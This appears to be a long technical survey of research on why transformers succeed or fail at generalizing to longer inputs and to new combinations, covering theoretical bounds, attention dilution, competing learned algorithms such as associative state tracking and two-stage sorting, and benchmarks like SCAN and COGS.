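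Izzo and colleagues argue that a short string can stand in for a long one. If a model's output depends only on the share of 1s in its input, a string with 6,000 ones and 4,000 zeros gives the same output as a string with six ones and four zeros. Two such models that agree on every short string must also agree on the long ones. Izzo and colleagues proved that every long string has a short stand-in, as long as the short strings can be of a certain length.

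For one layer, a sufficient training length grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, the seventh power of the period of the position vectors, and the square of the size of the weights. Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplies this part of the bound by 64. The length must also be at least about 2^(*p*/*γ*), where *p* is the precision in bits and *γ* is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one. At 8 bits, this is 256 tokens for a gap of 1 and 65,536 for a gap of 0.5.

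These guarantees cover the worst case, so shorter inputs may be enough. When Izzo and colleagues trained small models, the error on longer inputs leveled off. It settled at a lower level when the training inputs were longer and at a higher level when the task was more complex, consistent with the theory.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a training length that is sure to be enough for generalizing to longer inputs. If one existed, we could decide whether any two programs agree on every input by comparing them only up to that length, but no general method can decide this. For the smaller class of tasks that fixed-precision transformers can do, the paper gives a bound on the training length that grows exponentially with program size.

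*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to explain why transformers have difficulty with parity restricted to strings with at most *k* ones. For any fixed *k*, a C-RASP program can list the allowed totals (0, 2, 4 and so on), so the theory predicts eventual success. In practice, transformers fail even at *k* = 50. The paper shows that the number of training strings sufficient for this task grows at most exponentially with *k*. If that bound doubled with each additional 1, it would be around 10^15 strings at *k* = 50.

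Checking whether a string has more than *k* ones needs a much shorter program than restricted parity does, because the program only has to store the number *k*. The bound for this task grows much more slowly, and trained models generalized much better on it. Both bounds are upper limits, so they are consistent with the failure on restricted parity but don't prove that so many strings are necessary.

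*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad a class for useful bounds. But the class of fixed-precision tasks is somewhat too narrow, since transformers also generalize on some tasks outside it, such as deciding which of two symbols appears more often.

### The same weights on a longer input

A model that has learned a suitable procedure can still fail simply because the input has grown. An attention head turns scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that the right token scores 5 above all the others, which are tied. In an input of *n* tokens, the right token's weight is

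e^5 / (e^5 + *n* − 1),

which is about 0.79 at *n* = 40 and 0.27 at *n* = 400. The head has not changed, but ten times as many tokens now share the attention. If the right token carries the value 1 and all the others carry −1, the head's output falls from about 0.58 to −0.46. A later layer that looks only at the sign would then get the wrong answer.

The table gives the right token's weight for three different leads over the other tokens.

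| Lead in score | 40 tokens | 400 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 27% | 4% |
| 8 | 99% | 88% | 43% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

At 40 tokens, a lead of 8 is almost as good as a lead of 12, so the larger lead barely lowers the training loss. At 4,000 tokens, the difference is large. Two runs could therefore have nearly the same training loss and very different accuracy on long inputs, even if they had learned the same procedure. This simplified calculation doesn't show that dilution caused the spread among the addition runs.

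*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* avoids the problem by multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. A lead of 5 at 40 tokens then becomes about 8.1 at 400 tokens, and the weight on the right token rises to 89% instead of falling. Standard transformers lack this correction, so the theorem covers a more robust design than people usually train.

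### Remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies a task that should suit attention well. Each input is a list of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write 1" stores a 1, "ignore 0" has no effect, and after "read" the model must give the most recently written bit. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can represent the task.

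The training strings had 256 instructions. About 80% were "ignore", and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". The test strings were the same length but had a different mix. In the sparse test, 98% of instructions were "ignore", so writes were about 100 instructions apart on average, compared with 10 in training. In the dense test, only 10% were "ignore".

Any of these test strings could have occurred in training, but many were very unlikely to. Among reads more than 100 instructions into a training string, about one in 38,000 has no write in the previous 100 instructions. In the sparse test, more than a third of such reads have no write that recent.

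Liu and colleagues trained their standard model, which had six layers and 19 million weights, 500 times. These models made no errors on a fresh test set of 26,508 reads from the training distribution. On the sparse and dense tests, with about 350,000 reads each, error rates varied widely between seeds and even between checkpoints of the same run. Some runs did well, but the paper shows training curves for several model sizes, and most of those runs never reached zero errors. In a grid of five sets of initial weights and five data orders, both the weights and the order affected the results, and it was unclear which mattered more.

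A one-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, made no errors on the sparse and dense tests in any of 100 runs, after a twentieth as many training steps. So the training strings contained enough information for a network with a suitable structure to learn the rule, but transformers could fit them in other ways.

Dilution can explain some of the errors on sparse strings, where a single write has to stand out among hundreds of other tokens. It less naturally explains errors on the dense test, where the latest write is usually close but many older ones compete with it. For a simplified one-layer model, Liu and colleagues proved that even a head that puts all its attention on one token can pick the wrong write unless its weights satisfy an exact condition. They also trained a single-head model on strings of 500 instructions and tested it on one of more than 800. Its attention was correct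 early in the string but drifted to irrelevant tokens later.

Penalizing spread-out attention during training reduced errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Including sparse and dense strings in the training data helped most, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

### How well do the theories predict success?

C-RASP can't express a simplified version of the flip-flop task, so it correctly predicts that transformers will have trouble with it. In a broader comparison, Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do. They had length-generalization results on 16 tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of 135 models succeeded.

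C-RASP did best, with 13 correct predictions out of 16. Ten of the tasks were hard, so always predicting failure would have got 10 right. Two theories that are more permissive got only 8 right each. TC⁰ compares transformers to circuits of fixed depth, and MPC compares them to many computers exchanging messages.

Two of C-RASP's three errors were on tasks about matching brackets nested to a limited depth, which it predicted to be easy but no model solved. The third was the symbol-lookup task that a simple induction head can do. C-RASP predicted this to be hard because it has no way to look up a token by its content, but some models solved it. (The version of C-RASP in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* lets programs refer to neighboring positions, and it can express some tasks of this kind.)

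Across the theories, predictions that a task was hard were right much more often than predictions that it was easy. This makes sense because a prediction of "easy" often rests on weights that a researcher set by hand, which training may never find. A prediction of "hard" can also be right for the wrong reason. C-RASP predicts failure on parity because it can't express a solution that works at every length, but the models failed to fit even eight-bit strings, and a transformer can certainly represent parity at that length.

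Altabaa and colleagues used a similarly generous standard for tests at the trained lengths. They counted computing the parity of a few hidden positions in the input as an easy task, even though at most one of 25 runs succeeded at each input size from 64 upward. On binary addition, accuracy at larger sizes varied widely between seeds and improved with more data. They take this as a sign that the difficulty is in learning a solution rather than representing one.

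### A separate solution for each length

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found a related problem within the training range. Their tasks require tracking a changing state, for example by adding a list of numbers modulo *m*. They used more than 200,000 training runs to search for the smallest training set with which a model could learn each task.

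Transformers learned a single fixed length fairly efficiently but needed much more data for a mixture of lengths. If a model used the same procedure for every length, examples of one length would help it with the others. Such examples did help recurrent networks, but they helped transformers very little or even worsened their performance on the other lengths. Models that shared more between lengths also tended to do better beyond the training range. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn separate solutions for different lengths.

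The advantage of recurrent networks has been called an "induction bias", by analogy with the step in a mathematical proof that leads from one case to the next. A recurrent network has access to the past only through its stored state, so it has to apply the same update at every step. A transformer can read the whole input at every step and can compute the answer differently for each length. A model with a separate solution for each length from 1 to 40 would make no errors in training on those lengths but have no solution for length 41.

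The amount of data a transformer needs also depends heavily on the format. For sums modulo 5 of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out the running totals after reading the whole list, but about 2 million if it had to give each total as it read the corresponding number. A training set counted as large enough if at least one of 15 runs (five seeds at each of three learning rates) succeeded, so most runs may need more.

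### How often does training find a general solution?

Most of these theories predict one outcome per task, so they can't explain why two runs on the same task differ. For example, reversed addition with index hints has a short RASP-L program, but the ten addition runs differed widely at 100 digits.

The theorem about limit transformers implies that every transformer its idealized learner could pick is correct once the training inputs are long enough, so every run of the learner succeeds. With shorter training inputs, right and wrong algorithms may both remain, and chance can decide which one the learner picks. The parity models that wrote out a running tally behaved much like this. Some of the 20 runs succeeded after training on strings of up to 30 symbols, and all of them succeeded after training on strings of up to 40.

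But the theorem doesn't imply what share of runs should succeed at 30, or that the change should come before 40. That depends on how training gets from random initial weights to one of the solutions that fit. Zhu and Chiang's calculation of the fraction of weight settings that solve a task is only a first step toward understanding this. For now, the only way to find out how often a training recipe succeeds is to run it many times.

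## Which algorithms do the diverging models implement?

Two training runs can score differently on long inputs because they learned different procedures or because they learned the same procedure with different reliability. Researchers have to look inside the models to tell which. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* for models trained on a single task, and also measured the models' accuracy at each length. Their study provides the clearest link so far between a model's algorithm and how far the model extrapolates.

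### Tracking a row of objects

The models had to track the order of three or five objects through a series of moves and output the current order after each move. A move could be any rearrangement of the objects, so there were six possible moves and six possible orders with three objects, and 120 of each with five.

Here is a four-move example that starts from ABC:

| Move | Order afterwards | Swaps in the move |
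|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the first two | BAC | 1 (odd) |
| 2. Send the first to the end | ACB | 2 (even) |
| 3. Swap the last two | ABC | 1 (odd) |
| 4. Swap the first and last | CBA | 1 (odd) |

Any move can be built from swaps of two objects. The same move can be built in many ways, but the number of swaps is either always even or always odd, and this is the move's parity. A sequence of moves is odd if it contains an odd number of odd moves. Three of the four moves above are odd, so the final order, CBA, is an odd number of swaps away from ABC.

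The order of the moves matters as well as their number. If we swap the first two moves, they turn ABC into CBA instead of ACB.

The five-object version interests theorists because many other problems reduce to it, including evaluating logical expressions and simulating any machine with a fixed number of states. Theory also predicts that transformers will have trouble with it on longer inputs, since the final order determines the parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that the class of problems on which researchers expect transformers to generalize to longer inputs excludes even some easier tasks. In these tasks, a program can overwrite a variable but can't compute its new value from the old one.

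Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 moves and trained their models on 90% of them. Most of the models started from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model pretrained on ordinary text. Because a model outputs the order after every move, each sequence trains it on every length from 1 to 100.

### Combining blocks of moves

A person would apply the moves one at a time. A transformer that did this inside its layers would need about one layer per move, and this Pythia model has only 12. Li and colleagues found signs that each model used one of two other procedures, and no sign of step-by-step tracking.

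They call the first one the associative algorithm. It works because moves can be grouped without changing the result, as long as they stay in sequence. In the example, the first layer combines neighboring moves. Moves 1 and 2 together swap the last two objects (XYZ becomes XZY), and moves 3 and 4 together send the first object to the end (XYZ becomes YZX). The second layer combines these two blocks, so that ABC becomes ACB and then CBA.

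Each block contains a rule for turning the order of the objects before the block into the order after it, not the order itself at any moment. Layer *l* takes the block of 2^(*l*−1) moves that ends at the current position and joins it to the equally long block just before, so the blocks double in length at each layer. A sequence of *n* moves needs about log₂ *n* layers, which is two for 4 moves and seven for 100. Doubling the sequence's length adds only one layer.

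The second procedure, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes whether the number of odd moves so far is odd or even. Attention can gather all the odd moves at once, so this takes a fixed number of layers however long the sequence is. In the example, the count is three, which leaves only the orders BAC, ACB and CBA. The model then determines which of the three is right by combining blocks as before. For instance, if it finds that C is first, the order is CAB or CBA, and only CBA has the right parity.

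Counting first does not save any layers, because the second part still needs about log₂ *n* of them, but it could help early in training. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible orders, which reduces the loss by log 2, or about 0.69, for a model that is otherwise guessing. That is 39% of the loss from pure guessing with three objects (log 6, or about 1.79) and about 14% with five.

The second part is also hard to do with incomplete information. If one block of moves brings C to the middle, C's next position depends on what the next block does to the middle object. If the model has only the information about what that block does to the last object, C could end up in either of two positions, and the model needs the block's parity to choose between them. Li and colleagues leave this step of the algorithm unspecified because different runs seemed to represent the remaining information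 differently. They suspect that the models handle this step with a brittle mechanism that may rely partly on memorization.

For three objects, a transformer could in principle solve the task in a fixed number of layers. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) summarizes earlier proofs that such shortcuts exist for a class of tasks that includes this one, though they require wider layers. The doubling method works for any task of this general kind. Li and colleagues also looked for the fully parallel solution but did not find it.

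### Evidence from inside the models

Li and colleagues used activation patching to find out which vectors a model uses. They changed the first move of a sequence, which changes the final order. They then ran the model on the changed sequence, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at the first few positions with those from the original sequence. If the model went back to its original answer, the vectors at those positions must have carried the information about the first move that the answer depended on.

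If a model uses the associative algorithm on eight moves, information about the first move must be at position 2 after the first layer, position 4 after the second and position 8 after the third. Restoring the first three positions after the second layer should therefore have no effect, while restoring the first four should bring back the original answer. The number of positions that must be restored doubles with each layer. Some of the trained models showed this pattern.

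In the other models, patching in a middle region only partly restored the answer and left it with the wrong parity. The last position had evidently picked up the parity of the changed sequence in an earlier layer, so patching could no longer correct it. When the changed first move had the same parity as the original, these models showed the ordinary doubling pattern.

A linear probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's vectors at a given layer. It tests whether the information is present, whether or not the model uses it. In both groups of models, probes at deeper layers could read the order after longer sequences. In the parity-associative models, probes could also read the parity from early layers. With three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, which is what we would expect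 if it could read only the parity. In the associative models, probes could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all.

The parity-associative models also had attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd moves. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd moves than to even ones. The highest scores were 90% for three objects and 84% for five. In the associative models, no head scored above 6%. Their attention formed a rough tree with many extra branches, and later layers attended further back.

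The patching and probing results always agreed on which group a model belonged to. That is reassuring, because either method by itself could mislead.

### How far each algorithm reaches

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to some length and then got worse quickly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the whole order and for its parity. In associative models, the two cutoffs coincided. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer inputs.

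A smaller experiment shows the difference more directly. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 moves of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. After the second stage, all five models tracked order and parity perfectly through 25 moves. In the step from 25 to 50, the two models that had learned the associative algorithm handled the longer sequences, and the three parity-associative models did not. If success were unrelated to the algorithm, the two successful models would be the two associative ones by chance one time in ten. The result is suggestive by itself, and the cutoffs make it more convincing.

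But the associative models' cutoffs were also close to the training length, so they had not learned a general algorithm either. The algorithm itself may be one reason. Sequences of up to 100 moves require seven doublings, and the seventh joins blocks whose ends are 64 positions apart. Seven doublings are enough for 128 moves. Longer sequences need an eighth, which looks back 128 positions. A twelve-layer model has room for this step, but training never requires it. This calculation applies to the idealized algorithm, and real models could fail earlier for other reasons, such as attention that spreads out over longer inputs.

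### What decides which one a model learns

Li and colleagues trained models with the same design and starting weights on up to 12 orderings of the training data, and found that the order alone could change which algorithm a model learned.

GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had first trained on text. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had first trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in several ways, including their position encodings, and the experiments do not show which difference explains the results.

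A model's errors early in training indicate which algorithm it will end up with. In models that end up with the associative algorithm, accuracy on parity and on the full order improve together. Models that end up with the parity-associative algorithm first learn the parity over all 100 moves, and only then learn to get the order right. This difference is visible only when parity is scored separately, because exact match counts a wrong order as wrong whether or not its parity is right. The associative models also tended to learn faster and reach a lower loss.

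Li and colleagues could also push models toward one algorithm by training them on something else first:

- **Predicting parity.** When models first learned to output only whether the total was odd or even, they went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This worked for GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights, and it even converted text-trained Pythia models, which would otherwise have favored the associative algorithm.
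- **Predicting the next move in patterned sequences.** Li and colleagues generated sequences in which some moves tended to occur together, much as related words do in a document. Models that first learned to predict the next move in these sequences always learned the associative algorithm afterwards. A second set of patterns had the same effect.
- **Predicting the next move in random sequences.** This served as a control and left the split between algorithms unchanged, so familiarity with the symbols was not what made the difference.

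It makes sense that training on parity encourages an algorithm that starts with parity. It is less clear why the patterned sequences favor the other algorithm. Li and colleagues hoped that the curriculum of increasing lengths would also favor that other algorithm, but it had no obvious effect.

One weakness of these comparisons is that Li and colleagues did not patch and probe every model. They had found that the error pattern appears early, so they sorted the models into groups by their accuracy curves after 10,000 training steps. The shares for each kind of model, and the effects of the preliminary tasks, depend on this proxy.

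### The clock and the pizza

Li and colleagues also point out that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient. A model that runs the associative algorithm has to show the doubling pattern, but a model doing something more complicated might show it too. An earlier dispute about modular addition illustrates the risk of inferring an algorithm from its signature.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 = 2. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Some of these appeared to use what the researchers called the clock algorithm, adding the two numbers' angles just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Others appeared to use the pizza algorithm, taking the midpoint between the two numbers and checking which slice of the circle it fell into.

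The two methods give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks used several circles with different spacings, which compensated for this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, it got 33% of sums right, compared with 91% with three circles.

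The method a network seemed to use depended on its width and on how much its attention could vary. The clock and pizza networks in this comparison all scored 100% on held-out sums. They can't be compared out of distribution, because the task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, all the same length.

Later work suggests that the clock and pizza networks may use the same algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons together rather than one at a time, including in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the clock network has the same disc-shaped internal layout as the pizza network, and concluded that a true clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes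 both kinds of network with one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

Two networks can look different under one set of measurements and alike under another. The distinction between the associative and parity-associative algorithms is better supported, because it corresponds to a difference in behavior on long sequences. For extrapolation, that correspondence matters more than whether each name describes the mechanism exactly.

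### Two ways to sort

Models trained to classify strings of parentheses or to sort numbers also learn competing solutions. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no position encoding to sort 16 different whole numbers. All the runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Every model that learned the task sorted perfectly at the trained length.

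Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each model. Some models, which they call single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The accuracy of the others, which they call two-stage, fell to about zero. The single-stage models failed on longer lists, but the two-stage models sorted them almost perfectly, up to the longest list that the available numbers allowed.

To write the next number in the sorted list, the model has to find the smallest number that is larger than the current one. This is harder in longer lists because the numbers are closer together. With 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 256, the average gap between sorted neighbors is about 15. With 128 numbers it is about 2, and with 256 numbers every gap is 1.

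In a single-stage model, attention spreads over several of the next few numbers, and later parts of the network seem to choose among them. This works while the candidates are far apart. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers received a noticeable share of the attention in a single-stage model, compared with about 1.5 in a two-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the first-layer counts were 8.7 for the single-stage model and 3.1 for the two-stage model.

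In the two-stage models, when the next number is close, the first layer can often find it alone. When it is further away, the first layer seems to give the second an upper limit, so the second only has to search a narrow range. At typical gaps, the first layer's attention picks out the right number about 86% of the time, and the second layer's about 99.5%.

If crowding is the problem, single-stage models should fail on crowded lists of any length. They do fail to sort shuffled runs of consecutive whole numbers, even when the lists are no longer than those in training. Random training lists almost never contain such runs, so training did little to teach the models to sort them.

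Gatmiry and colleagues controlled the outcome by changing the scale of the initial weights. When both layers started at 0.010, 26 of 100 runs became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of them two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead made none of them two-stage. They suggest that larger initial weights give a layer an early advantage in training, and that if the first layer solves the task early, the second isn't needed and doesn't develop.

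Using all the layers is not always better, however. In the same study, the single-stage models extrapolated better than the two-stage models when the task was to find the smallest number in a list. The two-stage models had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which again happens more often in longer lists. The single-stage models had more trouble with repeated numbers. How well a procedure extrapolates depends on whether the inputs it handles badly become more common as the length grows.

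Single-stage models didn't fail on longer lists when each layer had two attention heads. In one such experiment, all the models were single-stage, and all of them sorted longer lists correctly. Whether a model can sort longer lists therefore depends on how precisely it carries out each step as well as on which algorithm it uses.

### What about addition?

The evidence on addition is indirect for now. Nobody appears to have published a similar study that compares the circuits of addition models with the same design and training, some of which extrapolate and some of which don't. The ten addition runs that Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained would be good candidates.

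*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of these algorithms. It rewrites a trained transformer as a program in a version of the RASP language. The first version of the program reproduces the model exactly if one rescaling step in the network can be simplified, but it may be millions of lines long. The method then deletes everything that has little effect on the output. It counts as successful if a shortened program matches the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

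For a model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, this reduced the extracted program from 16,201,616 lines to three. For a model that copies strings without repeated symbols, the extracted program is the induction-head procedure that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had proposed for the task.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They could extract programs from the models that extrapolated on eight algorithmic tasks, but not from the models that failed on longer inputs. On formal languages, they extracted programs for 9 of the 14 on which models extrapolated and for none of the 3 on which models didn't. Changing the seed or checkpoint could change whether a model extrapolated, and whether they could extract a program changed with it.

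These results suggest that the models that extrapolate tend to contain something close to a short program, while the others rely on many special cases. But the method also failed on five languages where the models did extrapolate, so a failure doesn't prove that a model lacks a short program. A model that does contain one may still not extrapolate. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a sorting model uses a single round of attention, much like the single-stage models that failed on crowded lists.

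Extrapolation may also depend on how attention finds the right token. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) compares a task that models solved by matching letters with one that they solved by going to a numbered position. Accuracy on the first stayed above 90% up to 53 times the training length, but the models barely extrapolated on the second. This compares two tasks, not runs on the same task, but it fits the success of index hints, which let a model match labels instead of counting positions. In *Extrapolation by Association*, longer related tasks helped addition more when the model used the same attention heads for both, though the evidence is preliminary and correlational.

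In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) repaired a failing addition model one fault at a time. The model was tiny and trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in a fixed layout such as 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so the model had seen every step that a three-digit sum requires. It got 92% of the two-digit sums right, averaged over five seeds.

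The first fault came from the layout of the sums, not the arithmetic. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Including this layout in training raised accuracy to 44%.

The second fault was a shortcut based on sums of two-digit numbers, where the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry from the tens and 0 if there isn't. The models had learned to treat that digit as a carry signal, so on sums of three-digit numbers they preferred 0 or 1 there to the correct digit. Targeted examples reversed this preference, while the same amount of extra ordinary data did not. Even so, fewer than 5% of the three-digit answers were entirely correct.

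After further training made the hundreds digit more reliable, a third fault remained. The models attached the wrong lower digits to correct upper ones, so when the first two digits of an answer were right, the whole answer was right only about half the time. Training on examples that showed which lower digits belong with which upper ones raised that share to about three quarters. More practice with the upper digits alone barely helped.

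## Does the same instability appear when known parts are combined in new ways?

Shintani's addition model had seen every pair of digits and every carry that a three-digit sum requires, but it could not combine them in a longer sum. Researchers also test compositional generalization directly by holding some combinations of familiar parts out of the training data. Runs that differ only in seed can produce different results on these tests too. The best evidence comes from models that learn to turn statements into questions, because researchers know which rules compete in that task and which training sentences favor each one.

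### Jumping around left twice

In SCAN, a benchmark of toy commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. "Jump around left" means doing that four times, which takes eight actions, and "jump around left thrice" takes 24.

One version of the benchmark, MCD1, omits all commands such as "jump around left twice" and "walk around left twice" from its training data. The training data still includes "jump around left thrice" and "jump opposite left twice" (turn left, turn left, jump, then the same again). The model therefore has examples of both "around left" and "twice", and only needs to repeat the eight actions for "jump around left" two times to carry out "jump around left twice".

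Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, found that a small transformer scored 96% when the test only put a new verb into familiar commands, but 8% on MCD1. Given "jump around left twice", it produced the actions for a command from its training data, such as "jump around left thrice" or "jump opposite left twice". Sometimes it produced 11 jumps, one short of the 12 for "jump around left thrice". It seemed to treat each long phrase as a unit instead of applying "twice" to whatever came before.

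Jiang and Bansal then trained the model to write two countdowns alongside the actions. For "walk left thrice", the actions are turn, walk, turn, walk, turn, walk. One countdown gives the number of repetitions still to come (2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the other gives the number of actions left in the current repetition (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). They trained five seeds on each of four versions of SCAN, including one that tests longer action sequences:

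| Seed | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 91.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 80.1% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 86.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100% | 100% |

The best run reached 100% on every version, so a table of best runs would hide the spread on MCD2. Jiang and Bansal trace that spread to commands like "jump after walk twice", in which only the second half has a repetition word. The MCD2 training data has no commands of this form. The countdowns don't help much because they track progress within one half of a command, not how the halves fit together.

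Plain transformers, without the countdowns, agreed much more closely because they all failed. In earlier tests that Jiang and Bansal cite, they averaged between 0.4% and 1.6% on the three MCD versions, with little variation. As with longer inputs, the seed matters most on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) showed that changing the training data can move a task from one end of this range to the other. It used a version of SCAN in which "jump" appears in training only by itself, while three other verbs appear in all kinds of commands. The test consists of 7,706 commands such as "jump twice", on which standard models had scored close to zero. Adding more verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", without enlarging the training set raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Accuracy varied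 a lot across five runs when there were few verbs, and less as the number of verbs grew.

Some of this narrowing is unavoidable. If five runs average 98%, none of them can score below 90%, whereas runs that average 50% can score anywhere from 0% to 100%. The result still matters to anyone training a single model, but the extra verbs may reduce the effect of the seed only by making the task easier.

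Patel and colleagues also looked at the vectors the models learned for each word. With more verbs in training, the vector for "jump" ended up closer to those of the other verbs, which makes the model more likely to treat them all alike. But the models did poorly on the new "jump" commands when most of the extra verbs appeared in only one command each instead of several.

A small design choice can affect accuracy on new combinations more than the seed does. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) compared three ways of scaling the word and position vectors in transformers trained on COGS, a benchmark that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas and tests models on new combinations of known parts. All three scalings gave 100% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, so that test could not reveal differences between scalings or between seeds. On the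 new combinations, they averaged 62%, 78% and 80%, with a standard deviation across runs of at most 6 points.

### Is the combination really new?

Different sequences of steps can have the same overall effect. Suppose one step sorts the letters of a string and another keeps only the most common letter. Sorting does not change which letter is most common, and sorting a single letter does nothing, so the two steps give the same result in either order. A model that has learned one order can get the other right without recombining anything, because both orders compute the same function from input to output.

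Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Their study suggests that many earlier successes on new combinations may depend on such overlaps. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of two to six functions to short strings of letters. The models learned the training sequences and got 90% to 100% of answers right when applying them to new strings.

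In one experiment, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random table, so practically no two sequences of functions had the same overall effect. Models that gave only the final answer scored 0% on new sequences, regardless of how many functions they contained. This is an average over five seeds, so all five must have scored 0%. Models that wrote out the result of each step scored almost perfectly.

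Another experiment used functions that often overlap, such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels. Here, models that gave only the final answer could do well, but their accuracy depended on how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data. Accuracy was 0.4% when none did, 45% when 70% did and 78% when all did.

Even partial overlap between training and test sequences helped. In that comparison, Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of strings. When they raised the cutoff to 95%, the models scored 84% on test sequences with no equivalent in training by that definition, because many sequences with weaker overlaps remained in the training set. A larger pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped substantially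 if the training set included other programs for the same function, and only minimally if it did not.

Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, or how often each function appears at each position in the sequence and next to every other function. Accuracy fell steadily as coverage in the test data moved further from coverage in the training data, even for models that wrote out every step. A function that never came first in training is a little like a digit at a position that never occurred in training. The study reports averages over seeds, so it does not show how much the runs differed, except where every run failed.

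### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" At least two rules would produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires working out the sentence's structure.

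The two rules give different results for the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The first auxiliary, "doesn't", is in the clause "who doesn't sing", which describes the unicorn. The main auxiliary is "does".

- **Linear rule:** "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- **Hierarchical rule:** "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

Only the second question is correct English. Linguists have long debated why children follow the hierarchical rule even though they probably hear few sentences that rule out the linear one. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) studied this problem in neural networks by training several network designs on questions that fit both rules. Only the designs with a built-in tree structure consistently favored the hierarchical rule on both this task and a related one about verb tenses.

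*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) describes a training set of 100,000 examples. Each is a statement followed by a marker that indicates whether the model should turn the statement into a question or copy it. Statements with a clause inside the subject, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing, appear only with the copying marker. The model therefore sees these statements and the question marker separately in training but together only in the test, which in this sense measures compositional generalization.

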